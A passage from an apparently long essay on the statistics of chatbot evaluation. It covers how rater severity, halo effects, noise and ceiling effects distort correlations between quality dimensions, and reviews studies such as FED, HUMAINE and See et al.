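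Two dimensions can also correlate because of how they are defined, as "Interesting" and "Maintains Context" did in USR. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) provides a clearer case. It computed six measures of reasoning automatically for seven language models on four datasets. There were no raters, so neither severity nor halo could affect the scores. Correctness and efficiency still correlated at 0.917 across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, mainly because the formula for efficiency includes correctness.

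Robustness, which they measured only on questions that the model had first answered correctly, correlated with efficiency at 0.566. To see how much of this came through correctness, they calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how two scores $x$ and $y$ would correlate among cases with the same value of a third score $z$:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{0.566 - 0.627 \times 0.917}{\sqrt{(1-0.627^2)(1-0.917^2)}} \approx -0.03$$

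Almost none of the correlation remained. The measure of whether consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other had no significant correlation with any of the other five measures. It is based on the reasoning itself, while correctness, robustness and efficiency all depend on the final answer. The 28 combinations reuse the same models and datasets, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 28 unrelated cases.

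Partial correlation is harder to interpret with human ratings. A researcher could control for the rater's overall score, but that score reflects both the real quality of the reply and any halo effect. If the correlation between fluency and consistency then disappeared, either real quality or halo could have caused the original correlation.

### Strict raters

Severity alone can make two unrelated dimensions correlate. Suppose that fluency and consistency have nothing to do with each other, and that a randomly chosen rater scores each response on both. On each dimension, the scores have a total variance of 1. Real differences between responses account for 0.3, differences in the raters' severity for 0.2 and random noise for 0.5. A rater is equally strict on both dimensions, so the severity is the only thing that the two scores share:

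$$r = \frac{0.2}{0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5} = 0.20$$

If five random raters score each response and the researcher averages their scores, the real differences stay at 0.3 while severity and noise shrink to a fifth:

$$r = \frac{0.04}{0.3 + 0.04 + 0.1} \approx 0.09$$

If the same five raters score every response, their severity cancels out and the correlation is 0. Adjusting for severity with a Rasch model has much the same effect.

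### Thorndike's halo

The halo effect is harder to remove than a rater's strictness because it varies from response to response. A strict rater gives every response low scores, but a rater influenced by the halo effect gives high scores on every dimension to the responses they happened to like. Having every rater score every response doesn't help, because the same rater may like one response and dislike the next. Averaging over raters helps if their likes and dislikes differ, but not if they all like the same responses, for example because of a joke.

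The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reports that he based his case on correlations that were too high by common-sense standards. In one example, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63.

Common sense works reasonably well for intelligence and voices but is less useful for chatbots, because nobody knows how strongly fluency and consistency ought to correlate. Nobody can therefore say that a correlation of 0.63 is too high. Campbell and Fiske point out that a high correlation between two measures could mean either that the traits are similar or that the measurement method affected both. They conclude that showing clearly which explanation is right requires at least two traits and at least two methods.

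A 1926 manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, suggests reducing halo by rating everyone on one ability before moving on to the next. Chatbot raters could score all the replies for fluency, then score them all for consistency. This takes longer because they have to read everything twice, and they may still remember which replies they liked.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Noise has the opposite effect to halo and severity. It lowers correlations, because random errors in one score have nothing to do with random errors in the other. Researchers therefore often correct a correlation for unreliability, dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

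$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}} = \frac{0.55}{\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.47}} \approx 0.97$$

Noise in the ratings can make two dimensions look more distinct than they are. For two dimensions with an observed correlation of 0.55 and reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.47, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.97, which suggests that noise accounts for almost all of the apparent difference between them.

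The formula is correct only if the errors in the two scores are independent. When one rater scores both dimensions, the errors aren't independent, because that rater's severity and halo affect both scores. Campbell and Fiske noted that errors correlate within a method but are independent across methods, and that this is probably true of all rating data. The formula counts the shared error as real agreement between the dimensions, then enlarges it.

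In the severity example, a single rating has a reliability of 0.3, so correcting for unreliability raises the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.67, although the true correlation is 0. Correlating one rater's fluency scores with another rater's consistency scores solves this problem, because one rater's strictness can't affect the other's scores. The table gives the results for three true correlations, with the same variances as before.

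| True correlation | Same rater, observed | Same rater, corrected | Different raters, observed | Different raters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A corrected correlation above 1 is impossible and should warn the researcher that something is wrong. A value of 0.67 gives no such warning.

If the 0.55 in the earlier calculation came from raters who scored both dimensions, the true correlation could be well below 0.97. If scores from different raters correlated at only 0.40, the corrected value would be 0.70. The correction is also sensitive to the reliabilities, which are hard to estimate in a small study. If the lower one were 0.37 instead of 0.47, the corrected value would rise from 0.97 to 1.09.

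Most studies with several raters per response already have the data for this. The researcher only has to pair the scores differently. The method doesn't work when each participant rates their own conversation, since nobody else took part in it. A third-party rater could supply the other score, but only as an outside observer.

### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske turned this idea into a general test. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should clearly correlate. They should also correlate more than measures that share neither trait nor method, and ideally more than measures of different traits by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar whichever method is used.

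One of their examples is a study by Mayo of 166 people, which had both peer ratings and objective measures of each person's intelligence and effort. The two peer ratings correlated at 0.66, but the two objective measures at only 0.10, which suggests a large halo effect. Unreliable objective measures could explain some of the gap, but their reliability isn't given. The peers' ratings of intelligence correlated no more strongly with the objective measure of intelligence than with the objective measure of effort (0.46 for both). Correcting the 0.66 for unreliability would have raised it to 0.78, further from the objective figure.

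When people rate chatbots, each rater can count as a method, which is how Campbell and Fiske treated the raters in Chi's 1937 study of the halo effect. Those ratings generally failed the stricter test, because different raters' scores for the same trait did not correlate more strongly than one rater's scores for different traits.

Two dimensions can fail this test and still be different qualities. The next table uses the same variances as before and a true correlation of 0.5. In the last column, a panel of five raters replaces each single rater.

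| Correlation between | Single raters | Panels of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same dimension, different raters | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Different dimensions, same raters | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Different dimensions, different raters | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The dimensions are clearly distinct, but with single raters they fail the stricter test (0.30 against 0.35). With panels of five, they pass it easily (0.68 against 0.43). Comparing the first and last rows gives the correct result in both columns, so that comparison is more useful when there are few raters.

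Dimensions can be hard to separate even for raters who know their subjects well. Campbell and Fiske also analysed a study in which 124 psychology students rated themselves and were rated by three teammates who had lived with them for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 for "assertive" and 0.43 for "talkative". Self-rated assertiveness, however, correlated at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. These differences are too small to mean much with 124 students, but the two traits were among the best measured of the 22 in the study. The DSTC12 organisers asked separately about skill, talent and capability, which are closer in meaning than assertiveness and talkativeness.

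However much data researchers collect, showing that consistency differs from fluency doesn't show that it differs from relevance. They therefore have to include in the test the dimensions most likely to be confused with consistency.

### What averaging over chatbots does

Many papers report correlations between chatbots' average scores, and these can be much higher than correlations between single ratings. In *Putting HUMANS first*, 776 participants each held one conversation of up to ten minutes with one of seven voice assistants, then scored it on all five dimensions. The researchers calculated both kinds of correlation.

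| Dimensions | Across 776 conversations | Across 7 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and overall satisfaction | 0.669 | 0.949 |
| Understanding and task effectiveness | 0.658 | 0.992 |
| Naturalness and task effectiveness | 0.528 | 0.946 |
| Response quality and task effectiveness | 0.793 | 0.986 |

Naturalness and task effectiveness had one of the lowest correlations across conversations, but their correlation across assistants was 0.946. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that one question could have replaced all five.

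Averaging can produce correlations like these from dimensions that are barely related. Suppose an assistant's general competence accounts for 15% of the variation in each of two scores, and the remaining 85% is unrelated between them. Across single conversations, the two scores then correlate at 0.15. Averaging 100 conversations per assistant reduces the unrelated part from 0.85 to 0.0085, and the expected correlation between assistants' averages rises to about 0.95 (0.15/0.1585).

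The researchers attribute the high correlations to this loss of variation between conversations and to having only seven assistants. The second reason is less convincing, because a small sample makes a correlation uncertain but doesn't systematically raise it. With seven assistants, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.949 runs from roughly 0.69 to 0.99.

Both columns are correct. The correlation across assistants shows a developer whether ranking assistants on understanding would give about the same order as ranking them on satisfaction. It doesn't show whether participants can tell the two apart, and it can hide differences that matter. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-mini-audio were only 0.13 points apart on understanding, which could be due to chance, but 0.53 apart on overall satisfaction.

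In the correlations across conversations, rater severity and halo can't be separated from real differences, because each participant rated a single conversation and nobody else rated it. The figures for the seven assistants are less affected by severity, because averaging over about 111 participants per assistant removes most of it.

The study's one measure that didn't come from participants was a software check of how many required steps the assistant completed in some tasks, such as booking a flight. GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7% and Qwen3-Omni 36.6%, yet participants gave them almost the same score for task effectiveness in these tasks (3.80 and 3.93). GPT-4o-mini-audio's voice was unstable, so a halo effect may have lowered its score. But the question also covered efficiency, and a participant could reasonably give an assistant a lower score for a slow booking.

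Across the seven assistants, completed steps correlated at 0.85 with ratings of task effectiveness and at 0.87 with overall satisfaction. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, the first correlation should be clearly higher, because completed steps and effectiveness ratings are both meant to measure task success. Seven assistants are too few to make a difference of 0.02 meaningful, but these correlations provide no evidence that the effectiveness ratings measure task success in particular.

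### Factor analysis

With five dimensions there are ten correlations to interpret, and with 16 there are 120. Factor analysis looks for a smaller number of unseen scores, called factors, that would reproduce the whole table. Each dimension has a loading on each factor, which is its correlation with the factor if the factors are unrelated. If a single factor is enough, the correlation between any two dimensions is the product of their loadings:

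$$r_{xy} = \lambda_x \lambda_y$$

For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor predict a correlation of 0.72. If fluency and grammar correlated at 0.72, and humour and engagingness also correlated strongly, but correlations between the two pairs were weak, one factor would fit badly and the analysis would need two.

A single factor fits the ten correlations between the five scores across conversations in *Putting HUMANS first* well, although the paper doesn't report a factor analysis. Loadings of 0.90 for response quality, 0.87 for both task effectiveness and overall satisfaction, 0.76 for understanding and 0.67 for naturalness reproduce all ten correlations to within 0.06. This factor would account for about two-thirds of the variation in the scores.

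Factor analysis starts from the correlations and can't show what caused them, so a single factor doesn't establish that the participants were judging one thing, "quality". One factor would also appear if the participants differed mainly in severity, or if each gave the same general impression in all five ratings.

Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar case, in which tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge used either words or pictures. Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, the difference between words and pictures for 21.5%, and the difference between mechanical and electrical content for 11.5%. The general factor could have been technical ability or, because every test was multiple-choice, skill at that format. Campbell and Fiske considered the factor uninterpretable until someone tested more varied traits with more varied methods.

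Research on job performance suggests that real ability and halo can both contribute substantially to correlations between dimensions. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) combined 90 years of studies in which people rated employees on several dimensions. They estimated that halo inflated the correlations between dimensions by 33% when supervisors did the rating. After they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variation, so some employees really did seem to be better at most parts of their job.

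That 60% depends heavily on the corrections. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* reports that the general factor in the same research accounted for 27.4% when the correlations between raters were left uncorrected. It also cites a finding that only 21–25% of the variation in performance ratings could be attributed to the person rated, so the choice of correction can affect the result as much as the data do.

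### One set of ratings, two estimates of halo

Halo has no agreed measure either. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers had defined and calculated rating errors inconsistently. A study from August 2026 shows that the problem persists and how much difference it can make.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether language models show more halo than trained people when they score student essays. The study used a Rasch model to predict each sub-score, then calculated the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a rater who scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument and structure higher than predicted, these differences correlate. The average of these correlations is the estimate of halo.

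The planned comparison used 12 AI judges' scores on Portuguese essays and human scores on two sets of English essays. The AI judges appeared to have more halo, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.15 for the people. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the AI judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, and fitted one Rasch model per essay set to the AI and human scores together.

| Essays | Humans, modelled alone | Humans, modelled with AI judges | AI judges, same model |
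|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07–0.36 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27–0.58 |

The result reversed, and the people generally showed more halo. Their scores hadn't changed, but the estimates for set 7 rose from almost zero to about 0.4.

This is probably because the model estimates each essay's quality from whatever scores it has. When two people are the only raters, a general impression that raises all their sub-scores also raises the estimate of the essay's quality, so little of it counts as halo. When the model also includes 11 AI judges, their scores largely determine the estimate. A person who likes an essay more than the AI judges do then scores it above the model's prediction on every trait. That could be halo, or the person may have noticed something good about the essay that the AI judges missed.

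Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the extra check only after the first result was known. Sunkavalli also warns against using uncorrected correlations between sub-scores as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several aspects of writing. These correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 for the people who scored the English essays.

When six of the AI judges in the study also scored each competency in a separate request, with no memory of their other scores, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Both figures come from the same judges scoring the same 125 essays, which avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of rater. People can't forget an earlier impression so easily, so the closest an evaluation designer can get with human raters is to have different people score each dimension.

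### When a low correlation misleads

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low correlation that the dimensions are distinct, when the scores may just be noisy. Even if two questions measure exactly the same quality, scores from different raters can correlate no higher than the square root of the product of the questions' reliabilities. In USR's ratings of PersonaChat responses, pairs of raters correlated at 0.30 on "Understandable" and 0.48 on "Natural". One rater's scores on "Understandable" could therefore be expected to correlate with another's on "Natural" at no more than 0.38 ($\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.48}$). An observed correlation of 0.35 would be close to that maximum, so it would not be good evidence that the questions measure two qualities.

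A ceiling can do the same thing even if the raters never make a mistake. Suppose fluency and consistency really are one quality, but the standard for fluency is lower, so that 95% of replies count as fluent and 50% as consistent. Every consistent reply is also fluent. The two labels nevertheless correlate at only 0.23:

$$r = \frac{0.50 - 0.95 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.50 \times 0.50}} \approx 0.23$$

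Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of scores lowers both reliabilities and correlations, and that the greatest danger is a range that is narrower for some traits than for others. They saw that the psychology students' tendency to rate themselves favourably narrowed the range of the self-ratings, which was partly why these agreed less well with other people's ratings. Leaving weak chatbots out of a study can also narrow the range of scores.

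Before treating a low correlation as a sign that two dimensions are distinct, a researcher therefore needs to check that both are reliable and that their scores vary. Checking the variation can also show whether a ceiling effect is a plausible explanation for a low correlation. *Putting HUMANS first* reports that understanding had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction across the seven assistants, and suggests that its scores were too uniformly high. But the assistants' average scores for understanding ranged from 4.04 to 5.37, a spread of 1.33 points, compared with 1.31 for naturalness. The correlations were 0.949 for understanding and 0.970 for naturalness, and with seven assistants a difference that small needs no explanation.

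## Studies that tested whether dimensions are distinct

Most studies of whether raters distinguish dimensions collect scores on many dimensions and check which ones correlate, so their results are as ambiguous as any correlation. A few studies instead change one feature of the text and measure which scores change. Their results are easier to interpret, although the studies are harder to run.

Correlations between dimensions vary a good deal across datasets. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai and colleagues (2021) compared existing human ratings from six kinds of text generation and found that most pairs of criteria correlated below 0.5. The highest correlation, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. Correlations can be even higher when people rate whole conversations with very different chatbots.

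### Ten qualities of a conversation

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced FED, a dataset of 124 text conversations: 40 with Google's Meena, 44 with the older chatbot Mitsuku and 40 between two people. Five Mechanical Turk workers read each conversation without knowing who the partner was. They first judged three of the partner's responses, then the whole conversation on ten dimensions, mostly by answering "no", "somewhat" or "yes".

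Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), in *FineD-Eval*, found that correlations between dialogue-level scores on ten dimensions ranged from 0.38 to 0.88. They counted 0.75 or more as strong and sorted the dimensions into three overlapping groups, leaving three dimensions ungrouped. The table shows the groups next to each partner's average scores. The last column shows the share of the gap between Mitsuku and humans that Meena closed.

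| Group | Dimension | Mitsuku | Meena | Human | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Coherence | 2.20 | 2.88 | 2.94 | 92% |
| Coherence | Understanding the user | 2.23 | 2.86 | 2.98 | 84% |
| Likeability | Likeability | 2.10 | 2.61 | 2.97 | 59% |
| Likeability | Flexibility | 2.22 | 2.72 | 2.97 | 67% |
| Likeability and topic depth | Informativeness | 2.10 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 67% |
| Topic depth | Topic depth | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 49% |
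| Topic depth | Diversity | 2.23 | 2.46 | 2.88 | 35% |
| On its own | Error recovery | 2.22 | 2.69 | 2.86 | 73% |
| On its own | Inquisitiveness | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.88 | 77% |
| On its own | Consistency (0–1) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 81% |

Humans came first, Meena second and Mitsuku last on every dimension. Pooling ratings of three such different partners produces high correlations even if workers distinguish the dimensions perfectly. Calculating the correlations separately for each partner would remove this effect.

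The last column is some evidence that workers distinguished the dimensions. Meena was almost as coherent as a person but only about halfway to a person's level on topic depth, and dimensions in the same group tend to have similar shares. However, workers may have judged both coherence and topic depth by the same general impression but had a lower standard for coherence, and so answered "yes" on coherence and only "somewhat" on topic depth.

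Of the three dimensions that were not grouped with others, inquisitiveness is the most believably distinct, because it has neither of the problems that affect the other two. Workers marked error recovery as not applicable in 25% of cases, since a partner who makes no errors can't recover from any. Consistency had the lowest agreement of the ten dimensions, at 0.56 compared with 0.77–0.84 for the others, and noise lowers correlations. If errors in the scores were independent, consistency would need a true correlation of roughly 0.90 with another dimension for the measured correlation to reach the 0.75 cut-off, while two of the better-measured dimensions would need only about 0.82.

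The agreement figures are also too high, because Mehri and Eskenazi deleted a label every time the workers disagreed. Their outlier rule removed the label furthest from the average of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away, and the furthest label is always that far away unless all five are identical.

### A second way to measure the same qualities

Campbell and Fiske's test for distinctness requires a second method of measurement, and Zhang and colleagues happened to build one. They trained three automatic measures on conversations between people, without human ratings. The coherence measure learned to distinguish real dialogues from ones with shuffled lines, and to give higher scores to dialogues whose answers were relevant to the questions. The likeability measure learned to give higher scores to dialogues with few contradictions and plenty of positive emotion, and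 the topic depth measure to those whose lines don't merely imply one another.

The table shows how each measure correlated with the workers' ratings in FED.

| Automatic measure | Coherence ratings | Likeability ratings | Topic depth ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Likeability | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Topic depth | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Each measure matched the ratings of its own dimension best. If workers had rated only their general impression on all three dimensions, the values in each row would be roughly equal. The difference is clearest for topic depth, at 0.57 against 0.23 for coherence, and much smaller between coherence and likeability.

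The pattern didn't hold in a second dataset, DSTC9-Interactive, where the coherence measure predicted topic depth ratings better than the topic depth measure did (0.18 against 0.13). Zhang and colleagues suspect the ratings are at fault, because DSTC9-Interactive had three annotators per dialogue, compared with five for FED, and its annotators agreed only moderately. Whatever the cause, raters may separate two dimensions in one study but not in another.

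### Thirty questions and a correlation above 1

HUMAINE's four named dimensions come from a pilot study that Petrova and colleagues ran before the main comparison of 28 models. They recruited 514 people, representative of the US population, to complete six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or following up on a job application. Each task used a different language model. Afterwards, participants answered 30 questions. Seven covered broad qualities such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, 21 covered narrower qualities within those, and two covered speed and whether they would use the model again.

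The researchers had planned for five factors: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. They tested this structure with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides beforehand which questions belong to which factor. Some estimated correlations between factors were above 1, including 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning.

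No two sets of scores can correlate at 1.006, but this figure is an estimate of how the factors would correlate without measurement error. Suppose, as a simplified example, that every question loads at 0.9 on its factor. Two questions about task effectiveness should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If a question about task effectiveness and one about reasoning correlate at 0.815, the estimate is

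$$\frac{0.815}{0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 1.006$$

Questions about effectiveness are then as closely related to questions about reasoning as they are to each other, so the division into two factors explains nothing. Effectiveness and reasoning may still be different qualities. Each participant answered all the questions about a conversation, so a general impression of it would produce the same result, and correcting for measurement error doesn't remove the effect of that impression.

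Petrova and colleagues also let the data suggest the factors. Models with three or five factors produced impossible values, in which the factors explained more than 100% of the variation in a question. Four factors were more stable. They settled on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Questions | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 |
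| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 |

Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, or how well a group of questions hangs together. For $k$ questions that vary equally and have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

All four values are high, and the researchers describe the dimensions as validated on that basis. But alpha uses only the correlations between questions in the same group. To test whether the dimensions are distinct, those correlations have to be compared with the correlations between questions in different groups. If participants answered all 28 questions from one general impression, so that every pair correlated at 0.6, any group of eight questions would have an alpha of 0.92 and any group of six would have 0.90, even if the groups were chosen at random.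 The actual values for trust and communication are almost exactly these.

The other two alphas imply average correlations of about 0.80, so those 14 questions are more closely related, but they could all belong to one dimension. The researchers say that effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness seem to form one closely related construct, which supports this. But they kept adaptiveness separate from task performance in the final four dimensions, as a compromise between the data and a useful level of detail. They don't report the correlations between the four dimensions or test how well the four fit the data.

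The main study offers some indirect evidence that the dimensions are distinct. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on both communication and fluidity, while Magistral ranked seventh on task performance and second on fluidity. Participants who couldn't tell the dimensions apart would have ranked the models almost identically on each one. However, many of the models were statistically close, so a difference of a few places could be chance.

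### Film recommendations

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tested 18 dimensions from a questionnaire designed for chatbots that recommend products. They recruited 124 crowd workers to read dialogues in which one person recommends films to another, and to rate the recommender from the other person's point of view. Each worker rated nine dialogues, plus a deliberately bad one as a check. Screening left 117 workers and 1,053 sets of ratings for 200 dialogues, or about five per dialogue.

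Each dimension had one question, with answers from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the scores for each dialogue, correlated the dimensions and grouped those that moved together:

- satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase
- user control, adaptability and attentiveness
- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and interaction adequacy did not group with any other dimension. The remaining dimensions formed three groups that were closely related to one another. Müller and colleagues conclude that these groups reflect a single impression because of a strong halo effect.

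Halo is plausible here. Workers took a median of 23 minutes to answer 18 questions on each of ten dialogues, which is under eight seconds per answer, including reading time. At that speed, a rater will probably form one opinion of a dialogue and adjust it slightly for each question. But people who trust a recommender and like its suggestions are more likely to use it, so some of the correlation would remain even with careful raters. At least four workers rated every dialogue, so the researchers could have correlated one worker's accuracy scores with another's satisfaction scores to check for halo, and others still can because the data were released.

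Humanness and rapport also had the lowest reliability of the 18 dimensions. A single worker's rating had a reliability of 0.12 for humanness and 0.15 for rapport, compared with 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging about five workers' ratings raised reliability to 0.41 for humanness, 0.47 for rapport, and 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction. If the errors were independent, average scores for humanness and satisfaction could correlate at no more than 0.53 ($\sqrt{0.41 \times 0.69}$), even if both measured the same thing. Noise could therefore explain some of the apparent independence of humanness.

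This explanation works less well for novelty. Its average scores had a reliability of 0.59, the same as user control and response quality, which were both grouped with other dimensions. Workers seem to have treated novelty as separate, which makes sense because a recommendation can be excellent even if the film is well known.

Humanness ratings may have been unreliable because every recommender was human. With almost no variation in humanness, workers' scores would mostly reflect their own rating habits. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well raters can judge the humanness of chatbots.

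### Zeros that should not be zero

Müller and colleagues also report reliability figures that should be read with caution. The one-way intraclass correlation was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 dimensions, which they attribute to some workers rating more strictly than others and so obscuring the differences between dialogues.

The figures of 0.12–0.30 come from a crossed model, which estimates the variance due to dialogues ($\sigma^2_d$), workers' severity ($\sigma^2_w$) and everything else ($\sigma^2_e$) separately. The reliability of one rating is then

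$$\frac{\sigma^2_d}{\sigma^2_d + \sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_e}$$

The one-way model doesn't separate severity from other errors, so it divides $\sigma^2_d$ by the sum of $\sigma^2_d$ and a single error term. If workers receive dialogues at random, as they did here, that error term should be about $\sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_e$. Both formulas then count severity as error and give about the same answer, so the one-way values should also lie near 0.12–0.30.

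They do agree for the transparency dimension, at 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't remove severity either, ranged from 0.14 to 0.28 across the dimensions. The researchers had also calculated that their design had an 80% chance of detecting an intraclass correlation as low as 0.06. Real values of up to 0.30 would be very unlikely to come out as zero 17 times, so the most likely explanation is that the software failed to fit the one-way model. The advice not to rely on one worker's rating still holds, because a reliability of 0.30 is also low.

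### Changing one feature of the chatbot

Unlike these studies, See and colleagues (2019) controlled what made one conversation better than another. For *What makes a good conversation?*, they built 28 versions of a PersonaChat chatbot that differed in how much they repeated themselves, how rare their words were, how closely their replies related to the user's last message, or how often they asked questions. More than 100 crowd workers evaluated each version. Workers chatted for six turns, then answered eight questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. See and colleagues used the Bayesian method of Kulikov and colleagues to adjust the scores for how harshly workers rated.

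The table shows some of the adjusted averages, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1. The versions with rarer words or a set rate of questions also avoid repetition.

| Partner | Engaging | Interesting | Inquisitive | Listening | Fluent | Makes sense | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot (beam search) | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.42 | 2.47 | 3.09 | 3.35 | 1.71 |
| Avoids repetition | 2.82 | 2.84 | 2.62 | 3.10 | 3.53 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
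| Uses rarer words | 2.91 | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.09 | 3.34 | 3.41 | 2.31 |
| Questions in 2% of replies | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.36 | 3.10 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 2.46 |
| Questions in 66% of replies | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.11 | 3.54 | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| Questions in nearly all replies | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.79 | 3.00 | 3.42 | 3.45 | 2.19 |
| Human | 3.04 | 2.92 | 2.44 | 3.32 | 3.36 | 3.68 | 3.35 |

Reducing repetition raised every score, including fluency, which rose by 0.44. This could be a halo effect, since saying the same thing twice doesn't make either sentence less grammatical. But the fluency question asked how naturally the partner spoke English, and a worker could reasonably find repetition unnatural. Because every score rose, the study can't distinguish a halo effect from a real improvement on every dimension.

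Changing how many questions the chatbot asked is more informative. Increasing the number from almost none to almost one per reply raised inquisitiveness scores by 0.43, while scores for fluency, listening and making sense fell by 0.10 or less. Workers evidently noticed the questions and mostly didn't let them affect their other scores. This was an easy case, because workers only had to say how much their partner had tried to get to know them.

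Using rarer words improved some qualities and worsened others. The interestingness scores hardly changed, but when the researchers had other workers choose the more interesting of two conversations, the version with rarer words won 84% of about 300 comparisons. It scored nearly 0.2 lower on both fluency and making sense than the version that only avoided repetition. Either drop could be due to chance, but fluency fell steadily as the words became rarer. A general impression of the chatbot can't explain why it seemed both more interesting and less fluent.

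One result suggests that one quality did affect the score for another. The researchers made a version whose replies stayed closer to what the worker had just said. After reading 100 examples, they judged it less likely to ignore the user. But workers scored it slightly lower on listening (3.13 against 3.21) and clearly lower on making sense (3.41 against 3.70). See and colleagues suggest that workers tolerate slightly nonsensical replies less than researchers do. If so, nonsense lowered the listening score. The drop in listening is small enough to be due to chance, but the score didn't rise as expected.

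### Engaging but not human

The most engaging version of the chatbot asked questions in 66% of its replies and scored 2.99 for engagingness, almost level with real people at 3.04. It scored 2.35 for humanness, a full point below real people. Workers enjoyed talking to it even though they could tell it was probably a bot.

Comparing only the chatbots would have hidden the difference between engagingness and humanness. Across all 28 versions, the published averages for the two correlate at 0.94, because the worst versions were bad at both. Among the chatbots, an engagingness of 3.04 corresponds to a humanness of about 2.5, but human partners with that engagingness scored 3.35 for humanness.

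Humanness is an unusual dimension, however, because workers were guessing whether their partner was a bot or a human, which has a correct answer. They could separate humanness from enjoyment more easily than they could separate, say, engagingness from interestingness, whose averages were nearly identical in most versions.

### Confident answers seem more accurate

When scores move separately, they show that raters can distinguish some dimensions. To show that one quality affects the score for another, researchers need to know what the correct score would have been. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested for this effect in single responses from language models: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

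In their first test, crowd workers checked pairs of responses for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. In some pairs, one response belonged to a different request. For example, someone might ask how to make sloe gin and get an accurate explanation of how to change a tyre. Such a response is irrelevant but no less factual, and workers were explicitly instructed to pass correct but irrelevant responses on factuality and contradiction.

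Workers rightly rated these responses lower on relevance. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request. Ratings of repetition, refusal and formatting did not change. The leakage therefore affected ratings of factuality, which takes effort to check, but not of refusals, which are easy to see.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by giving five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which were much more common in the cautious condition.

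| Tone | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: workers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Workers reported about a third as many factual errors in authoritative responses as in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many. Workers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but confident writing presumably made this seem unnecessary.

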